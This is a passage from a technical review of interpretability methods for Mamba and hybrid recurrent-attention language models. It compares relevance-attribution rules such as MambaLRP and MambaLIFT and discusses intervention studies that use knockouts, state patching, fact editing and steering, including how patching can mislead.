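Conserving relevance isn't enough to make a rule faithful. Treating the gate value as a constant conserves relevance but scores lower than the ordinary gradient, which counts the product twice.

The rule for the recurrence matters most. On ImageNet, nearly the whole score disappears once the gradient can pass through the selective parameters. The gradient describes only very small changes, so it fails as a guide to selection's effects in the test, where removing a feature also changes the step sizes. The lost score therefore doesn't imply that selection hardly affects the output.

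In the three-token example, the unrolled weights did badly on the deletion test because the last token erased more than it wrote. This result suggests that such strong erasure is uncommon in these models, since a method that does not account for it would otherwise be unlikely to do so well.

### Maps of long texts and images

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method to look for long-range memory in Mamba-130M. They had the model summarise 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and found the ten most relevant tokens for each generated word. Most were among the last few tokens, but some lay thousands of tokens back. When the model gave 1972 as the year of an album in a text of 5,775 tokens, the map marked earlier dates as relevant. A wide spread of relevance does not by itself show good memory. In Llama-2, a transformer, relevance was spread more evenly, but beyond 4,000 tokens the model produced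 nonsense, and the relevant tokens were mostly line breaks and start markers.

Another test hid a passkey in filler text. In one case, a larger Mamba model correctly completed the key, 6300, but the relevance map attributed the answer to an earlier sentence about room 6300. Judged by accuracy alone, this would have been a successful retrieval. Deleting the sentence about the room would test the map's explanation, but the paper reports only the map.

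*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps of Vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the maps and the gaze covered almost the same areas, but the linear correlation between their intensities was close to zero. Agreement was better on medical images. Resemblance to human gaze, like overlap with an object's outline, is only an indirect test of a map.

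### Giving selection its own share

Kakati and Puhan designed MambaLIFT to assign part of the relevance to the selection mechanism. Their preprint, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, covers two image classifiers, VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B, whose recurrences have one state dimension per channel and no output gate.

Like integrated gradients, MambaLIFT divides the difference between the score for the real input and the score for a reference. It runs the network on both and then works backwards, dividing the change in each operation's output among the changes in its inputs. For a product of a and b, with reference values a₀ and b₀ and changes δa and δb, the output changes by

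ab − a₀b₀ = b₀ δa + a₀ δb + δa δb

The first term goes to a and the second to b. The third is an interaction, which exists only because both factors changed, and each factor gets half of it.

At the third token of the example's real sequence, forgetting reduces the first state dimension from 4 to 1, because the decay factor is 1/4. In an empty reference, the state and the step size are both 0, so the decay factor is 1. The division goes as follows.

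1. The change in the state, from 0 to 4, contributes 1 × 4 = 4.
2. The change in the decay factor contributes nothing by itself, because the reference state has nothing to erase.
3. The interaction is −3/4 × 4 = −3, and each factor gets −1.5.

The state's share is 2.5 and the decay factor's is −1.5, for a total of 1. The decay factor's share passes to the step size and, through it, to token 3. MambaLRP would assign the whole 1 to the state and nothing to the decay factor.

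A write is the product of three factors, Δ_t, B_t and u_t. Each two-way interaction is again split equally between its two factors, and the three-way interaction is split equally among all three. If all three factors rise from zero, each gets a third of the write. All three factors belong to the same token, so within one layer this division moves relevance between channels but not between tokens. Forgetting and the readout move relevance between tokens, because the decay factor and C_t belong to the current token while the state comes largely from earlier ones.

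With the same rules, the whole three-token example comes out like this:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant selection (MambaLRP) | 0.504 | 0.520 | 4.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.304 | 0.751 | 2.969 |
| Shared interactions (MambaLIFT) | 2.986 | 0.726 | 1.312 |

Each row adds up to 5.024. For token 3's score, MambaLIFT adds the 4 that the token writes and subtracts half of the 5.376 that it erases. Integrated gradients would give the same half for a single product whose factors move in a straight line from the reference. But integrated gradients follows a straight path in the tokens, so the decay factors and the state change along curves.

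### Results on held-out images

Kakati and Puhan took 2,000 ImageNet images and used 1,000 of them for calibration, choosing the settings with the highest faithfulness scores on VMamba-T. They kept the other 1,000 for the final comparison. They ran integrated gradients with the same four noise references as MambaLIFT, and also with a single image in the dataset's mean colour. Deleted pixels took on the mean colour as well:

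| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, matched noise references | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| Propagation with the normalisation rule only | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT leads MambaLRP by 0.28 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger one, and both differences are statistically significant. It leads integrated gradients with matched references by much more, 1.62 and 1.13. Changing the reference raised the score of integrated gradients about sixfold, so a poor result for that method may be due more to the reference than to the method itself.

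When Kakati and Puhan replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image, MambaLIFT stayed well ahead of integrated gradients but lost its clear lead over MambaLRP. On VMamba-T, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between MambaLIFT and MambaLRP was 0.003 to 0.118, and MambaLIFT met only their criterion for being no worse. On VMamba-B, the interval was −0.029 to 0.087, and they counted the two methods as equivalent.

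The calibration results also cast doubt on whether sharing the interactions explains MambaLIFT's lead. With a mean-colour reference, its best score was 3.831, slightly below MambaLRP's 3.848. MambaLIFT reached 4.098 only with noise references. Both methods also depend heavily on a rule for convolutions that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. Without this rule, MambaLIFT with noise references scored 2.789 and MambaLRP scored 1.891.

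MambaLIFT needs far more computation than MambaLRP or integrated gradients. With four references, it took at least 3.2 seconds to produce an explanation for VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP and 0.19 seconds for integrated gradients. Part of the difference comes from MambaLIFT's higher numerical precision.

### Constant selection or shared interactions

MambaLRP holds selection constant, which requires no reference, so its map depends on one less choice. But as with implicit attention, the map doesn't explain why an earlier word had so little influence. This may be acceptable when the question is, for example, which words support a classification, and the deletion scores are good.

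MambaLIFT reports selection separately. On VMamba-T, selection's share was negative in 9 of the 14 blocks, while the share of the content that the layers wrote was positive in all 14. But these shares depend on the reference. Kakati and Puhan compared maps from a black and a mean-colour reference, without the special convolution rule. The average score differences to be explained were almost the same (8.93 and 8.94), but the rank correlation between the maps was only 0.11.

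The shares also depend on how the rule divides interactions. In the example, the rule could assign the whole interaction of −3 to the state, which gives the state 1 and the decay factor 0, or to the decay factor, which gives the state 4 and the decay factor −3. Kakati and Puhan tried both versions on VMamba-T. Both conserved the total, but the rank correlation with their usual maps was 0.94 when the interaction went to the state and 0.54 when it went to the decay factor.

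Splitting the interaction equally favours neither factor and agrees with the Shapley value for a single product, but Kakati and Puhan point out that this doesn't make the explanation of the whole network a Shapley attribution. Another rule that treats both factors alike would divide the interaction in proportion to what each contributes by itself, which is 4 for the state and 0 for the decay factor. Here that rule gives the state 1 and the decay factor 0, as constant selection does. The negative share for forgetting therefore comes partly from the choice of an equal split, although the forgetting itself is real.

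### Exact conservation and the effects of interventions

Kakati and Puhan checked conservation at 138 points in VMamba-T and found it exact to within rounding error. They also planted four mistakes in their code to see whether their tests would catch them. One was a wrong SiLU derivative for inputs equal to the reference. It left conservation intact, and they caught it only by comparing with ordinary gradients.

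They then tested whether a mechanism's share predicts how much the class score drops when the mechanism is reset to its reference value. They did this in one block at a time and left the other computations unchanged. With noise references, the rank correlation between share and drop was 0.29 for the written content, 0.24 for the whole state-space branch, −0.09 for selection, and −0.11 for memory, the part that the state carries from one step to the next.

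For very small changes, shares and effects agreed to within 0.14 percent, so a faulty calculation is unlikely to be the cause. With full-sized changes, the mechanisms interact, and the effect of resetting the whole branch differed from the sum of the effects of resetting its content, skip term and selection separately.

The mismatch was clearest for memory across the whole network. On 250 images with noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30 percent of the score difference to memory. When Kakati and Puhan stopped every layer from carrying differences forward, the class score rose by 29 percent of that difference instead of falling by 30 percent.

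## Testing attributions by intervening on the model

An intervention changes a value or a connection inside a model to see what happens to the output. A probe can show that a state contains certain information, and an attribution divides a score among tokens or internal parts, but only an intervention tests whether the output depends on that information. Kakati and Puhan intervened on an image classifier by resetting parts of it, and found that MambaLIFT's shares mostly failed to predict the effect.

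Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found that a probe can read information that a model's remaining layers no longer use. They gave twelve language models questions that required working out a person's name and then using it to look up a place. After the lookup, a linear probe could still read the name from the residual stream in all twelve models. But in three of them, copying the residual stream at that point into another prompt no longer made the model look up that person's place.

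### Cutting a weight and replacing a state

A knockout sets a token-to-token weight α_(i,j) to zero, so the output at token i no longer includes token j's contribution. Patching, or transplanting, copies an internal value, such as a recurrent state or a token output, from the model's run on one prompt (the donor) into its run on another (the recipient). Steering multiplies or shifts some internal values while the model runs.

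Like implicit attention, a knockout doesn't capture how much a token erases within its own layer. It removes what the token wrote but leaves the token's step size unchanged, so the token still erases as much as before. But a knockout does show whether later layers use the information that passes through the connection, which the attention weights can't show.

In a transformer, researchers can patch the stored key and value of a single token in an attention layer. But a recurrent state at token t combines everything the layer has kept from the first t tokens, so patching it replaces the information from all of them at once.

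Suppose we replace the state after the second token, (4, 2.4), with (4.067, 4.067), the state at the same point in the sequence 0, 4.067, 0.992. The final output rises only from 5.024 to 5.057, because the first token's contribution falls by 0.504 while the second's rises by 0.537.

One remedy is to use prompts that differ in a single word. If the donor's inputs are 0 and 2 and the step sizes are unchanged, its state is (2, 2), and the patched output is 4.52. The drop of 0.504 now comes from the first token. In a real model, changing the word would also change its step size and write vector, so the effect would include any change in how much the word erased.

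### Early work on facts and circuits

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) was among the first papers to apply these methods from transformer research to Mamba. It used causal tracing, which disrupts a run with noise, restores one internal value from a clean run and measures how well this recovers the correct answer. Middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the subject, such as the end of a person's name, while later layers mattered most at the last token of the prompt. Researchers had already found this pattern in transformers.

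They also edited facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model completes a statement differently. A good edit has to work when the statement is reworded and leave other facts unchanged. For example, an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to soccer shouldn't also change LeBron James's.

According to the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, edits succeeded in a range of layers and worked best in the output projection. In early layers, edits to the projection that feeds the recurrence tended to change unrelated facts too. Edits to the gate's projection became unpredictable after layer 30. Because edits succeed in so many layers, a successful edit isn't evidence that the model stored the original fact where the edit was made.

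In the same year, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso published a workshop paper on indirect object identification in Mamba. In this task, the model must continue a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked for a circuit, a set of components that perform the task together. Mohan and colleagues list the paper among studies that trace information through Mamba's layers by removing components.

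### How facts reach the last token

Sharma and colleagues had blocked information from one token to all later tokens, and considered it difficult to block it more selectively. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut the connection between two particular tokens by setting its implicit attention weight to zero. They did this in nine consecutive layers at once and moved this window through the network.

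The prompts were unfinished facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject and the other words express the relation. For each cut, they measured how the probability of the correct next token changed. They tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger Falcon-Mamba, and GPT-2, a transformer. The main comparison used 672 facts that all the models completed correctly.

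| Source cut off from the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | probability falls, mostly in layers past the middle | same | same |
| Relation words | falls in late layers, then rises | falls in late layers, then rises | falls in very early layers |
| The last token itself | falls in late layers, then rises sharply | no strong dependence | little effect |
| First token | little effect | little effect | clear effect |

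The subject matters in much the same way in all the models. Mamba-1 differs from Mamba-2 mainly in how strongly it depends on the last token's own write. Endy and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture but did not identify which one is responsible.

The cuts do not block every route. The short convolution copies part of each token into the next few positions, and information about the subject can also pass through the relation words. A fall in the probability shows that the direct connection matters, but the information may have taken another route if the probability doesn't fall.

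Cutting the last token's weight on itself across the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct token to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this strange result. The final layers may normally spread probability over several possible continuations, or the cut may cause them to produce extreme scores.

The size of the window also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5 percent of the smallest model's layers, and the cuts harmed that model much more than the larger ones. Narrower windows had weaker effects and made the small models behave more like the large ones, but the critical region for the subject stayed in the same place.

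Endy and colleagues then sorted the channels by how slowly their contents fade. Cutting the subject's connections in only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. They describe this analysis as correlational. Part of the result follows from the definition of a fast-fading channel, which has almost no weight left on a token several positions back, so setting that weight to zero changes very little.

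### The reported bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan and colleagues used interventions to improve a model as well as to explain it. In a paper at ICML 2026, they identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M's 24 layers as a bottleneck. They split each layer's parameters into components, only a few of which the model uses at a time, and used entropy to measure how evenly the computation was spread over them. The entropy was 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21.

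Mohan and colleagues trace much of the bottleneck to the step-size bias, a learned constant that the layer adds before applying softplus to compute Δ_t. Removing it changed 45 percent of the model's predictions. The bias plausibly matters, since step sizes control both writing and forgetting, and Yarden and colleagues had restored a model's recall by transplanting them. Mamba works on more than one timescale, however, because the token changes Δ_t and each channel has 16 decay rates, so Mohan and colleagues are wrong to infer a single timescale from the fixed bias.

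To steer the model, the researchers selected the 668 of layer 20's 768 values that varied strongly between texts and set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing any one of 435 values reduced accuracy by more than 2 percent, so they multiplied those values by five. They doubled another 155 whose removal made little difference. The steered Mamba-130M found a fact hidden in a long text 92 percent of the time, up from 84 percent, and its score on a question-answering test rose from 66.7 to 76 percent. Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27 percent.

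Their other tests of the same layer do not fit together well:

| Change to layer 20 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the step-size-sensitive values, tested on IFEval | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Multiply the 590 selected values by five | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Set the step-size-sensitive values to zero | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Remove the layer's activations | 63.5% | 77.0% |

The first row shows no gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, although the paper reports a 17.5 percent gain on it elsewhere. The other rows measure next-token prediction, but the unmodified model scores 47.0 percent in one and 63.5 percent in the others. Most importantly, setting the values to zero improves performance far more than amplifying them does. If these values contained useful information that the layer was holding back, removing them should reduce performance.

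Mohan and colleagues explain that the layer amplifies some values too much and suppresses others, so both changes can help. This explanation could fit almost any result. Layer 20 does stand out, because removing the activations of layer 19 or 21 instead of layer 20 reduced accuracy to about a third. But these experiments give little reason to think that layer 20's problem is a lack of capacity.

The evidence that these values hold facts is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Disturbing them raised Mamba's perplexity on factual prompts by amounts that varied across nine relations, from 46 percent for continents to 475 percent for capitals. The 394.1 percent increase given in the paper is for just one relation, the network that originally broadcast a programme.

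Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7 percent on the long-context benchmark RULER, compared with 72.6 percent for the original, and 68 percent on Long Range Arena, compared with 52 percent. But Stable-Mamba has three parallel recurrences, extra gates and some attention, and the researchers did not test these changes separately. Its better scores could come from the attention alone, so they don't confirm the diagnosis of layer 20. The texts were also short for tests of long context, at 1,000 tokens for RULER and 100 for Long Range Arena.

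### Recurrent layers and attention in hybrid models

Dao and Gu guessed that the attention layers of a hybrid model look up individual earlier tokens. Two 2026 studies support this and show what the recurrent layers contribute to the lookup.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested two Qwen3.5 models, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, and two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which use Mamba-2. Each prompt listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19, an attention layer, is the first to retrieve the answer. Zeng and colleagues intervened on the block of three recurrent layers just before it. For the transplants, the donor and recipient prompts had the same list but asked about different keys.

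| Intervention in Qwen3.5-9B | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the block's recurrent outputs | still 100% correct, but layer 19's attention to the right pair falls from 0.83 to 0.06 |
| Transplant the block's output at the last token | the model gives the donor's answer in 99% of cases |
| Transplant the block's recurrent states just before the last token | donor's answer in 99% |
| Transplant the block's input at the last token | donor's answer in 0% |
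| Transplant the recurrent states of the first block or the one just before this block | donor's answer in 0% |

The two prompts differ only in the key they ask about, so only that difference can redirect the answer, even though each transplanted state also contains the whole list. However, the recurrent layers had to carry the key across only a few tokens, because the prompt repeats it just before the answer, in the words "The value of mango is".

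Zeng and colleagues also recomputed layer 19's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the recurrent block. The layer attended most to the right pair in only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys. The recurrent block therefore supplies the query that attention uses to search the list, and has little effect on how the list is stored.

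The computation also carries over between architectures. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding block in Granite4.0-1B with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 1 percent with no block there. When they switched off the recurrent part of the inserted block, accuracy fell to 28 percent. Transfer from the larger Granite model to Qwen3.5-9B worked less well, with 46 percent accuracy compared with 75 percent for the original block.

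Larger models spread the task across several blocks. In Qwen3.5-27B, transplanting any single block failed to redirect the answer, but transplanting five together redirected it in 98 percent of cases. Removing those five blocks left accuracy at 100 percent, so other parts of the model could still produce the answer.

Kale and colleagues asked a harder question, in which the key does not appear in the question at all. A text says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, then asks where the ball is. The model has to find Alice before it can find the office. They copied the residual stream at the last token into a second story, in which the places were different:

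- If the copied vector contains the answer, the model should favour the office.
- If it contains the name Alice, the model should favour the garden, where Alice is in the second story.
- If it contains only the position of the fact in the list, the model should favour the kitchen, which belongs to the person now in that position.

A fourth place, which none of these explanations predicts, served as the reference. Each experiment generally used 200 generated stories.

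In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and the Granite hybrid, the vector acted mainly as the name before the last attention layer and as the answer after it. Attention accounted for 95 percent of this conversion in Nemotron-H, although only 4 of the model's 28 layers that mix information between tokens use attention. Eight heads in the last attention layer could reproduce nearly the whole effect.

The recurrent layers carry the name to that point. Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of certain recurrent layers in a run about Alice with those from a matching run about Bob. Part of the lookup then switched to Bob in all four hybrids they tested. As a control, they did the same with other recurrent layers that seemed to add little to the key. This could also create some of the lookup for Bob, but it left the lookup for Alice nearly intact.

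The recurrent layers after the last attention layer can also retrieve facts themselves. Kale and colleagues replaced these layers' recurrent states with states from another prompt, in which Alice was in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, or the other way round. Comparing the two replacements cancels what the states have in common and leaves the effect of swapping the places. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 when the answer depended on where Alice was. Swapping two places that the question did not concern multiplied them by only 1.06.

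This second retrieval is weaker than the one through attention. It changed the odds but usually not the model's first choice, because attention had already put the original answer well ahead. When Kale and colleagues removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the model's first choice was the place from the new state rose by 22 percentage points. Four of seven hybrids showed the effect. One of them, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, derives from a 12-billion-parameter model that didn't show it, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model retrieves facts this way.

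### Have interventions reached single state dimensions?

None of these studies traces information from one token to another through a single state dimension. Endy and colleagues cut connections in groups of channels. Zeng and colleagues transplanted complete recurrent states, as did Kale and colleagues. Mohan and colleagues removed values one at a time, but these were not dimensions of the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues stopped one state dimension from fading but did not test which tokens benefited.

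Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) come closest to this kind of test in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave the seven-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and prompted it to complete one of them. It recalled statements at the beginning and end of the list best. They then looked for long-memory channels, defined as those where, at the end of the list, more than 70 percent of the state dimensions still retained at least 70 percent of what the first token had written to them. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

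Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most such channels and set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement, which erases what the channels held at that point. Recall of the first statement fell sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

This links early words to a particular group of channels and is evidence that the recurrence in those channels carries those words to the end. The comparison with random channels is weaker than it looks, though, because most channels would have lost the first statement anyway. A fairer control would erase the slow channels at a different statement and check that recall of the first one is preserved.

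Slow decay also doesn't explain why the model remembers the first statement better than those in the middle, which have had less time to fade. In another experiment, they started layer 31 with random numbers in its state instead of zeros, and recall improved mainly in the middle of the list. Early statements may therefore benefit from being written into an empty state.

Each token-to-token weight is a sum over the state dimensions, so a researcher can test one dimension directly by removing its term. In the three-token example, removing only the first dimension's term from token 1's weight lowers the final output by 0.5, and removing only the second's lowers it by 0.004. A researcher could do the same in a trained model and measure the effect on the predicted word. The result would be easier to interpret in Mamba-1, where each dimension has its own decay rate, than in Mamba-2.

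### How patching can mislead

Researchers often replace only part of a vector, such as the part along a probe's direction. This replacement can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in a 2024 paper that Kale and colleagues cite.

The three-token example shows how the illusion arises if we include two more state dimensions. The third, used earlier, stores the sum of all writes but is not read out. The fourth has a readout weight of 1 but receives no writes, so it always holds zero. Neither dimension affects the output.

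For the inputs 4, 2 and 1, the third dimension ends at 8 and the output is 5.024. If the first input is 0 and the step sizes stay the same, the third dimension ends at 4 and the output is 4.52. We can then patch the second run with the first, but only along the direction that weights the third and fourth dimensions equally. The runs differ by (4, 0) in these two dimensions, and the projection of that difference onto the direction is (2, 2). The patch therefore adds 2 to the fourth dimension, and the output rises to 6.52, higher than in either original run.

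The patch moved information from a dimension that the layer never reads into one that it reads but never fills, so it only seems to show that the direction carries information about the first token. Mohan and colleagues' patches of groups found with probes or an autoencoder are open to the same objection, because the patches do not show that the model itself uses those groups in the same way.

Removing a component creates another problem, because the rest of the model may receive values that never occurred in training. When Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent outputs of Qwen3.5-9B's first block, retrieval accuracy fell to about zero, but perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model had lost far more than retrieval. When they replaced the block with a simple linear function of each token, accuracy returned to 100 percent, so retrieval did not need the block's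 recurrence.

An intervention that has no effect can mislead too. Zeng and colleagues also transplanted the outputs of the three recurrent layers before layer 19. None changed the answer when transplanted alone, but transplanting all three together almost always did. Testing only single layers would have missed their role.

Kale and colleagues avoid removing values where they can, and replace each one with a value that the same model produced for a closely matched prompt. Each transplanted state is realistic by itself, but the combination of states may be one that no text would produce, because the other layers still hold the history of the run being patched. The researchers therefore also measure how far the patched runs stray from ordinary ones.
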